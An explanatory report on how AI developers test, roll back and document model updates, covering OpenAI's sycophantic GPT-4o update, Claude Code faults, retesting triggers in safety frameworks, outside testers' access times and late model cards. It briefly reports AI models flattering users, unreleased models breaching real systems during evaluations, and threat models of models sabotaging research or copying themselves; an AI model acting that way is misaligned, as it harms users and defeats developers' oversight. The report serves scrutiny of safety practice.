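A few weeks later, OpenAI caught another faulty update on its own, this one meant to improve the length of o4-mini's answers. It withdrew the update on 6 June 2025 because automated monitoring had found more content flags. OpenAI didn't define these flags, but they are presumably warnings from filters that look for material that breaks its rules.

This is how checks after release are supposed to work. OpenAI noticed a change in a measure it was already tracking and reversed the update. Its announcement didn't mention any user complaints. The case also shows that changing something as seemingly harmless as length can affect other things.

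However, OpenAI gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how serious the problem was. If the new snapshot wrote longer answers, the filters might have flagged more only because there was more text to check. This kind of monitoring also detects only what a developer has decided to count. In April OpenAI was watching user feedback and other signals after the release, but it had no established measure of sycophancy that could have alerted it to the problem.

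### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was imperfect and the A/B results looked good
- add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and improve its other evaluations
- give more weight to spot checks
- let volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase before launch
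- announce updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and explain their known limitations

The promise about announcements is the easiest to check, and OpenAI's record was mixed at first. It deployed the o4-mini snapshot about a month after the promise, but its release notes have an entry only for the snapshot's withdrawal. The promise may not have applied, because it covered models in ChatGPT and OpenAI didn't specify whether this snapshot was in ChatGPT, the API or both.

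OpenAI has since announced even minor changes. In January 2026, it published a note when it altered the system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) covered a February update to the same model, which Altman described as "Not a huge change".

On 24 June 2026, OpenAI told developers in its API changelog that it had updated the snapshot behind `chat-latest`, but not how the new model differed. Its page of model release notes for ChatGPT has no entry for that date. Its more general page for ChatGPT users, *ChatGPT release notes*, does describe an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 24 June. The updated model was supposed to follow complex instructions more reliably, give better advice and make better use of the user's location. The August update also appears only on the general page.

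In fact, OpenAI published a note for ChatGPT users about each of the five times it replaced the model behind a `chat-latest` name between February and August 2026. It has therefore largely kept its promise to announce updates, although a developer who reads only the API changelog wouldn't learn what had changed. (There are exceptions elsewhere, such as a cut in thinking time in January 2026 that OpenAI's notes first record in February.)

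OpenAI has done worse at disclosing known limitations. In June 2025 it warned ChatGPT users that a new voice model could vary unexpectedly in tone and pitch, and that a search update might produce longer answers. But its notes on those five `chat-latest` replacements list no weaknesses in the new models. They read more like advertisements, with phrases such as "more tasteful and cohesive".

There is some evidence that OpenAI added the sycophancy tests. On 15 August 2025, after users complained that GPT-5 was too reserved, OpenAI made it warmer, the same sort of change that had gone wrong in April. This time it reported that its internal evaluations showed no increase in sycophancy, though it gave no numbers.

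The notes on the five replacements between February and August 2026 include no such result. It would have been particularly useful in June, when OpenAI wrote that the new model should "adapt more effectively" if users push back on an answer. This is an improvement if the user is right, but giving way to a user who is wrong is one of the most common forms of sycophancy. OpenAI may well have tested for this, but its note doesn't mention a test.

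Outsiders have little way to check OpenAI's promise to block bad launches, because they don't normally hear about the candidates it rejects. The company also has commercial reasons to release models that people enjoy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned employees of severe competition and linked to a memo setting a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson told them that the company looks at whether users return because returning users show that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but the daily return rate was also one of the measures that made HH look good.

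### Faults in Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had similar problems in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its tool for writing software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three changes in the software and settings around its models. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort, changed how it handled the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to the system prompt. It reversed or fixed them after 34, 15 and 4 days respectively. The API wasn't affected.

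The second change was supposed to save money and time by clearing the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a Claude Code session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude went on working without a record of why it had chosen its approach. It seemed forgetful and repetitive to users.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. When Anthropic later repeated the automated review of the faulty code with more of the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

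Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting Claude's final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. It tested the instruction for several weeks and saw no decline in the evaluations it ran. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

OpenAI had lacked a test for the fault in its update. Anthropic ran plenty of tests, but on too narrow a range of tasks and on software that differed from what customers had. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from the usual ones. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the exact public version, to run broad evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to roll out more gradually any change that might make Claude less capable.

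### Does a quick rollback make small updates safe?

A developer could argue, with some justification, that small updates don't need much testing because it can reverse them within days. OpenAI began withdrawing HH three days after it had reached everyone, and another month of the same tests probably wouldn't have revealed the fault. Users also try things that no tester thinks of. The few days of excessive praise presumably did no more than irritate most of the people who received it.

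But a small change can still reach many people. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI. If an update seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial with 100,000 people would produce about one case, which the developer would be unlikely to notice or connect to the update. There would be about 5,000 cases if the update were released to all 500 million.

Rollback also depends on someone noticing the fault. People complained about HH because its flattery was ridiculous. Users who believe the flattery have no reason to complain and may even give it a thumbs-up, so the people at greatest risk from a sycophantic model are among the least likely to report it. A subtler version could stay in use for months, as GG apparently did.

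Developers could reduce the risk by releasing updates more slowly. OpenAI went from a small trial to all its users in about a day, which seems unnecessarily fast for a change in personality. If it had limited the update to 1% of users for a week, far fewer people would have received HH. But the users in the A/B test had liked the model, so extra time would have helped only if OpenAI had also looked for something other than approval. The planned alpha phase has a similar limitation, since people who volunteer to test a chatbot are probably more alert to its faults than people who turn to it in a crisis.

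## When does an update call for new tests of dangerous capabilities?

A rollback can't undo harm that a dangerous capability has already caused, so developers have to test for such capabilities before release. The most thorough tests need outside experts and laboratory studies, and no company could repeat them for every change to a chatbot. Safety frameworks therefore set triggers, which are conditions under which a new or updated model needs another assessment.

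Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all require a fresh assessment when a new model is much more capable than earlier ones. For smaller updates, each company judges for itself whether the model has improved enough to need one, and none has published a numerical threshold. An update can therefore reach millions of people without a full round of dangerous-capability tests, and outsiders can rarely check whether that was the right decision.

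### What the current frameworks require

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework but still used the existing thresholds to classify GPT-6 Astra in September.

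| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Published risk analysis if "significantly more capable" than all models already analysed | Tests for "every frontier model" it plans to release | Full assessment before first external deployment |
| Point release | Same rule as for a new model | Tests after "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" | Full assessment if two conditions hold |
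| Preview | No separate rule | No separate rule | Possible exemption for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers |
| Internal use | Published analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risks of certain kinds | Tests for agents that are "a substantial increase in the capability frontier" | Review of safeguards for some high-risk uses |
| Elapsed time | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | No fixed interval | No fixed interval |
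| Wider deployment | No separate rule | Tests after "any significant change in the deployment conditions" that makes earlier reports inapplicable | One factor in judging the remaining risk |

OpenAI's general rule is that its framework covers any new or updated model with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks its existing safeguards don't address. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological threat, and the Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Once OpenAI has safeguards for High, a model could improve considerably without coming near Critical, and OpenAI could reasonably conclude that its framework doesn't call for new tests.

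The trigger for incremental updates is harder to apply, because a company has to measure a model's capability before it can find an unexpected increase. OpenAI deals with this partly with two kinds of test. Scalable evaluations are automated and fairly cheap, and OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It follows them with deep dives, such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts, if its Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence.

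But OpenAI promises the automated tests only for models that its framework covers. If it fine-tunes a model that was below the High threshold, it ordinarily assumes that the result needs no additional safety measures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, mentions "lighter-touch" tests when the company releases an updated model, but says only that OpenAI "may from time to time" run them.

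Google DeepMind has a more detailed procedure for updates. After a round of post-training, it looks for "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance", using information such as the model's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment only if it also believes the increase could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. To help it decide, it may run short, automated versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

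General benchmarks are a poor measure of some dangerous capabilities. If Google gave a model extra training in virology, its average score across maths, coding and general knowledge might hardly change, even though it had become much better at a subject that matters for biological weapons. The automated tests for dangerous capabilities would be more likely to detect this, but Google hasn't committed to running them on every update.

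Google's second condition is new. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, new capabilities or a material increase in performance were enough to require a further assessment. One sensible argument for the change is that a model far below a dangerous level can improve a lot and still pose little risk, but the change also gives Google more discretion. The frontierrisk newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgment "with limited external accountability".

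Anthropic's rule requires it to publish a risk analysis when it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The rule also covers point releases. Anthropic doesn't specify which tests the analysis must include, because it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about suitable evaluations. Leaving the tests unspecified lets the company replace those that have become too easy, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company has done too little.

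### Previews, wider access and internal use

OpenAI's and Google's rules apply when people outside the company get access to a model, even if it is called a preview. A new frontier model should therefore get its main assessment before the public preview. The generally available version that follows is an update to the same model and needs another full assessment only if it has improved enough. Google's exemption for trusted testers applies only if the responsible people inside the company accept the remaining risk.

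Anthropic's policy is less clear about restricted previews. Its timing rules cover "publicly deployed" models and some internal ones, but don't specify whether an invitation-only release such as Claude Mythos Preview counts as public. Anthropic can voluntarily include such models in its reports.

A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights if more people can use it or users can do more with it. OpenAI's framework is the most explicit about this, with examples that include letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists the reversibility of a deployment among the factors that affect when developers need to test. A company about to publish a model's weights has a particularly strong reason to test again, since it won't be able to withdraw them.

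The rules for internal use are less complete. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, although it also reviews high-risk internal uses of models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's rules cover significant internal agents, and the company can choose to test a checkpoint during development if it expects a severe risk. Anthropic's 30-day rule applies to internal models that might automate research or act against their developers' intentions. Its staff could use such a model throughout the 30 days and while the company decided whether the rule applied.

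### From fourfold compute to Risk Reports

Under the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic used to require a fuller assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months. Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. For example, doubling both makes a fourfold increase.

A number like this leaves less room for wishful thinking than "significantly more capable", but it measures the compute that goes into a model rather than what the model can do. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before. A company relying on compute alone could therefore miss a large improvement from post-training.

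The time limit helped to cover that gap. It also allowed for people getting more out of an unchanged model over time, by finding better prompts and building better software around it. OpenAI therefore treats any one capability test result as a lower bound on what users might eventually get the model to do.

But a short interval can make tests worse. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that the first version required tests every three months and that the company once finished three days late. It used the extra days to get better performance out of the model, which made the evaluations more reliable. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

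In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced the old trigger with two main mechanisms, Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis between reports if a new model is significantly more capable. The roadmap lists safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic doesn't treat these goals as hard commitments.

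A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's models that are public on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. For each model or group of similar models, Anthropic has to present evidence about capabilities and behaviour and describe the safeguards. It then assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve the report.

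Outside review is required only in limited cases. Anthropic must arrange it if a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a very high degree and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also request a review.

The new system has an advantage for a company that releases many small updates, because someone has to consider the whole line of models at least twice a year, even if no single release seemed important. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the system "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic has also revised the policy four times since February, including a change in May to the rules for analyses between reports, so the current triggers may not last long.

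Six months is also a long time for some product lines, since Google and OpenAI have replaced some models within weeks. If either company published Risk Reports on Anthropic's schedule, a model could be released and replaced between two reports. Anthropic's models usually stay available long enough to appear in at least one.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a weaker time-based rule, under which the company decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update, if the model is similarly safe or safer under European rules, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception avoids work on a report that will soon be out of date, but it also lets OpenAI skip reassessing a model that people are already using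 because of a planned release that may be delayed.

### Why the comparison point matters

A rule that calls for new tests when a model improves needs a starting point from which to measure the improvement. Suppose a model scores 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge and has a full assessment. Its developer's rule is to repeat that assessment after a rise of at least 5 points. The developer then releases ten updates, each of which adds 3 points.

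| Update | Score | Rise since previous release | Rise since last full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 56 | 3 | 6, so retest |
| 3 | 59 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 62 | 3 | 6, so retest |
| 10 | 80 | 3 | 6, so retest |

Under the 5-point rule, a developer that compares each update with the previous release never retests, although the score rises by 30 points overall. If it compared the same updates with the last fully assessed model, it would retest at every second update.

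Google uses the safer comparison. It measures change "relative to the last checkpoint subject to a critical capability assessment", so small gains add up. Its second condition could still prevent a retest if Google believed the total increase was harmless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't give a comparison point for an "unexpectedly significant" increase, but its six-monthly check covers changes since the model's report was last updated.

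Anthropic compares a new model with all the models whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. This works well if each analysis is thorough. However, if a system card for a small update relied mostly on older tests, the updated model could still become the new comparison point. The Risk Reports limit this problem but don't remove it, because if the hypothetical developer released an update every month, the score could rise by 18 points between reports six months apart.

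### How a small test can miss an improvement

Even with the right comparison point, a test may be too small to show whether a model has improved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated attack on a computer network. The checkpoint tested in April 2026 completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and the one tested in May completed it in 6 of 10.

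The later checkpoint succeeded twice as often, in six of ten runs compared with three of ten, but the difference could easily be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance alone would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37, using Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small samples). Researchers conventionally look for a figure below 5%. To reach it, the May checkpoint would have needed nine successes in its ten runs.

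AISI's results don't show that the checkpoints were equally capable either. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, a tester would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That many runs may be practical for a multiple-choice test, but a long simulated attack takes much more time and computing power.

The difference would matter if it were real. If attempts are independent and nobody stops the attacker, a model with a 30% success rate has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, compared with 94% for a model with a 60% success rate. But the April result had already shown that the model could complete the attack, so a developer deciding whether it needed strong safeguards had no reason to wait for May.

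A developer that retests only after proving an improvement will therefore miss many real ones. It would be safer to retest unless the evidence rules out a large improvement. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to its thresholds, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed one because it couldn't rule this out. It first warned that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, then ran more evaluations before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that these evaluations led the company to place the model at that level, the first time it had done so.

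### How long outside testers get

Developers also invite outside organisations to test some models before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists published figures up to April 2026 for how long these testers had access. The author used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checked only some of the entries. The list omits models for which nobody published a duration.

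| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks (accounts differ) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
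| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. METR received o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and finished evaluating it on 9 September, three days before OpenAI released it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. METR had about that long with GPT-5, receiving its first checkpoint four weeks before release. The other periods in the table are much shorter, except possibly the one for o3 and o4-mini.

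A tester with only brief access to a model can be left with nothing useful to report. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. The model was released on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time and decided not to give a formal assessment.

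The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days in some cases. It also reported that testers often worked with earlier checkpoints, not the released versions. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the released models.

OpenAI's answer is plausible for checkpoints from the last days before a release. Automated tests can also do in hours what once took people weeks. But the GPT-4o update in the same month showed that a little more post-training could change a model's behaviour considerably, and outsiders who have seen only one of two versions can't confirm that the two are nearly identical. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, AISI an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5.

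It can be reasonable to test a different version from the one being released. OpenAI tries to test for dangerous capabilities on a version that rarely refuses requests, because refusals could hide those capabilities. Outside testers also need a model that stays the same until they finish. A developer could give them a nearly finished checkpoint for several weeks, then run the same automated tests on that checkpoint and on the final model. If the results differed much, the developer could delay the release.

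Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. El Colombiano's *¿Miedo por la IA?* added that Google had voluntarily given the US government early access and would collect testers' comments before a general release. The US government had already set up a voluntary process for testing the most powerful models before launch, after briefly forcing Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models.

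Google made Argon generally available 13 days after the announcement. The government may have had the model for longer, but testers who first got access on 30 September had fewer than half of the EU code's 20 business days.

### Is a test at release too late?

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues against relying on tests tied to release, because even a thorough test of the exact version customers will get can't prevent harm before release. Thieves could steal a powerful model's weights while it is still secret, or employees could misuse it. A model with aims its developer didn't intend might sabotage research or copy itself to other computers. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wants them to forecast what their next models will be able to do, and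 to secure and monitor models during development.

Events in 2026 strengthened this argument. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Earlier testing alone wouldn't have prevented such incidents, because the tests themselves gave the models an opportunity to do harm. Developers also need secure places to run the tests.

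OpenAI has since put more emphasis on the period before release. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring and more secure research environments. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate precautions for research, internal use and public release, with alignment tests and close monitoring at the internal stage.

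METR still regards the test at release as probably necessary, because it can stop outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or learning how to make weapons of mass destruction. Release can open a model that only employees had used to millions of strangers, some of whom will try to misuse it. The developer may also have changed the model since its earlier tests. And the safety filters and access rules that will protect the public may not be finished until shortly before release, in which case earlier tests can't show how well they work.

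A test at release is also easier for outsiders to check. Internal use can spread gradually and in private, so it may be hard to establish when it became widespread enough to require a test. A public release has a date, and people can ask for the test results. This doesn't help with a silent update, because nobody outside the company knows it happened.

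## What happens to model cards and safety reports?

When a developer releases a model publicly, outsiders can at least check whether a safety document came out with it. In spring 2025, these documents were often late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. By 2026, both companies usually published something by release day. It is now harder to work out which version of a model each test result describes, and whether the developer tested the released version.

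### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

| Date in 2025 | Release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Free experimental version | None |
| 4 April | Paid preview of the March model | None |
| 16 April | | Short model card |
| 28 April | | Longer card with dangerous-capability results |
| 6 May | Second preview | |
| 9 May | | Revised card covering the March and May models |
| 5 June | Third preview | |
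| 17 June | GA model | |
| Later in June | | Technical report and another revision of the card |

The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), gave benchmark scores and the results of five automated tests, including one that measured how often the model broke Google's content rules. Google listed dangerous-capability evaluations among its tests but gave no results from them, saying a separate report was "coming soon".

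TIME reported that Google published those results on 28 April, 34 days after release, in a 17-page version of the card. Customers who had used the paid preview since its launch got the results only eight days before Google replaced the model.

Google found that the March model hadn't reached any of the critical levels in its safety framework, but had reached an alert threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. Google sets these thresholds well below the critical levels to get an early warning. It responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. The delay kept the warning from the public for a month, but it didn't hide a model that Google considered too dangerous to release.

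Google gave three reasons for the delay. The first was that it had already tested the model internally. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes a 2 April statement in which a spokesperson said Google had completed "pre-release testing" and that documentation was "forthcoming". The spokesperson mentioned evaluations during development and others by a separate internal team, but did not mention dangerous-capability tests.

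The second reason was that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch this on 3 April. According to TIME's account of the interview, she said Google used experimental releases to offer a model in a limited way, gather feedback and improve it, and would publish a card when the model was ready for production.

This policy would be reasonable for a small trial, because a developer might replace the model before anyone finished reading a long report on it. But days before the interview, Google had opened the model to all free Gemini users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. The day after the interview, Google began selling access to the model as a preview.

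Google's third reason was that it published a detailed technical report only once per model family, after general availability. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, worried that versions fine-tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity would get no published results of their own, although fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

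The rule also gives no date for a report on a model that never becomes generally available. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, has no card for the experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro, although Google did publish one for Gemini 3 Pro, which never left preview.

Bankston suspected that Google hadn't finished its safety tests before the release. On 16 April, Google listed dangerous-capability evaluations among the tests "held prior to release", but the 9 May revision of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) omits that phrase. In the revision, Google said its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. The change may have been ordinary editing, but the two versions don't settle whether Bankston was right or how much Google knew about the March model itself at release.

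### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Their *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), organised and published by the campaign group PauseAI UK, argues that labelling a publicly accessible model experimental "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations". The letter now has 63 signatories.

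They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to publish a timetable for its future safety reports. They also asked it to say which government agencies and other outsiders had tested each model, and when.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by AISI, the British government's testing body. Google also told TIME that the companies Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had been among the testers. But Google had given AISI the model only after the March release, so AISI's findings couldn't have affected the decision to release that first version, though they could have improved later ones.

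The signatories were right about what counts as deployment, since a model poses the same risks to its users whatever its label. But a deadline alone would achieve less than they hoped. Google could have met a three-week deadline with its 16 April model card, which contained none of the most important results. A useful rule would also have to specify what the document must include.

Google was more cautious with Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro considers several hypotheses before answering. When it announced the mode in May 2025, Google said it was "taking extra time" for frontier safety evaluations and would start with trusted testers, according to IT Brief New Zealand. This plan was much closer to the limited release Doshi had described.

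### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in its API on 14 April 2025 and said it wouldn't publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". As Kahn and Nolan explain, OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, including o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

Benchmark scores support this. In its May card, Google compared Gemini with other companies' models, using figures those companies had reported. GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and o3 scored 69.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% and o3 scored 83.3%. OpenAI (2025) published a full system card for o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1's release.

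OpenAI had a fair case for skipping expensive tests of GPT-4.1's dangerous capabilities, because if a stronger model isn't dangerous in some respect, GPT-4.1 probably isn't either. But a system card also covers problems that can be worse in a weaker model, such as how often it invents facts or how easily users can talk it out of a refusal.

OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's older card couldn't substitute for a new one. Customers could read cards for a weaker model and a stronger one, but OpenAI had not published one for GPT-4.1.

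A month later, OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 but no model card. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* describes the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page OpenAI launched on 14 May with results for several models, including GPT-4.1. Paying ChatGPT users got the model the same day, according to the Sizzltek wiki's *GPT-4.1*. Developers had already been building products on it for 30 days.

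Other companies drew similar criticism. Kahn and Nolan report that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In late August, TIME reported that xAI hadn't released a safety report for Grok 4, which had come out in July.

### How soon documents appear now

The table shows how long after each release the developer published its first safety document. For most of Google's models, the dates come from Google DeepMind's index, which gives only the latest date for each card. If that date matches the model's release date, the card must have existed by release.

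| Model or product | Label or type | Released | First safety document | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | New research tool | February 2025 | System card | 22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Experimental | 5 Feb 2025 | None in Google's index | None published |
| GPT-4.5 | Preview | 27 Feb 2025 | System card, same day | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental | 25 Mar 2025 | Card without dangerous-capability results, 16 Apr | 22 |
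| GPT-4.1 | API model | 14 Apr 2025 | Results page, 14 May | 30 |
| o3 and o4-mini | New models | 16 Apr 2025 | System card, same day | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (05-06) | Preview | 6 May 2025 | Revised card with new cybersecurity results, 9 May | 3 |
| GPT-5 | New model | 7 Aug 2025 | System card, same day | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Point release | 12 Nov 2025 | Addendum, same day | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | Card, by release | 0 |
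| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Preview | 19 Feb 2026 | Card, by release | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Point release | 5 May 2026 | System card, 4 May | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GA | 19 May 2026 | Card, by release | 0 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Preview | 30 Jun 2026 | Card, same day | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | GA | 2 Sep 2026 | Card, by release | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | GA | 13 Oct 2026 | Card, by release | 0 |

A release's label is a poor guide to whether a model card or safety report will accompany it. OpenAI (2025) published a card at launch for GPT-4.5, a "research preview", but there was none for GPT-4.1, a finished product. Every release in the table from August 2025 onwards had a card or report by the day it opened to the public. Early users of Argon, which Google at first withheld from the public, may have had to wait longer for a card.

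A document published promptly isn't necessarily thorough. The table also leaves out updates that keep the same model name, which may get only a release note. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has sections on disallowed content, attempts to get around the model's rules, and mental health conversations with simulated users. OpenAI dated the card 4 May and replaced the model behind `chat-latest` on 28 May, so by June the card described the previous model.

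### Four kinds of safety document

OpenAI and Google now publish safety documents in four main forms, not counting periodic reports such as Anthropic's Risk Reports. The most familiar is a full card for each new model. The card is dated and describes the model at release, so readers can return to it years later.

But a full card can go out of date even without a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explained that ChatGPT's router learned continuously from real use, including when users switched models and which responses they preferred. The mix of models answering questions could therefore change after the card came out.

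An addendum is a shorter document that covers a new version and refers readers to an earlier card for the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) provides updated baseline results and describes the safety measures as "largely the same" as those for GPT-5. Readers need both documents and have to work out which safety measures differ.

A company can also revise one card in place as the model changes. Google says in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it may update its cards, for example to add evaluations of a revised model. This keeps the latest information together, but Google's index of cards has only one link per card, so a reader who wants an older version may have to find a copy elsewhere.

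The fourth form is a live results page such as OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub. It makes models easy to compare, and its labels can be precise, as in eWeek's account of the results, which lists two dated versions of GPT-4o separately. But most models scored about 0.99 out of 1 for refusing harmful requests, which leaves almost no room to show improvement. OpenAI says it regularly changes its methods when tests stop revealing meaningful differences. A change in a score from one year to the next may therefore come from a new test rather than a safer model.

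### One card, several names

Revising a model card in place can be confusing, as with the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. On 16 April Google called the model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", although it had run the benchmarks on `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25`. On 9 May it added a footnote renaming the earlier model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", and "Preview" now meant the new model of 6 May.

Google didn't apply the new names consistently. In the May card's section on deception, it wrote that "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" had failed every attempt at 8 of 11 challenges. But the card's summary shows that Google hadn't run those tests on the May preview, so the sentence must refer to the March model. Google revised the names again when Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available. *Gemini 2.5*, Google's technical report, calls the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25".

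Some of the March model's scores also changed. Google reported these scores as percentage-point differences from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Negative numbers are better on the three safety tests, because they mean fewer violations, and positive numbers are better on the other two tests.

| Test | March model, April card | March model, May card | May model, May card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | −3.6 | −7.0 | −8.6 |
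| Multilingual safety | −2.1 | −2.14 | −1.87 |
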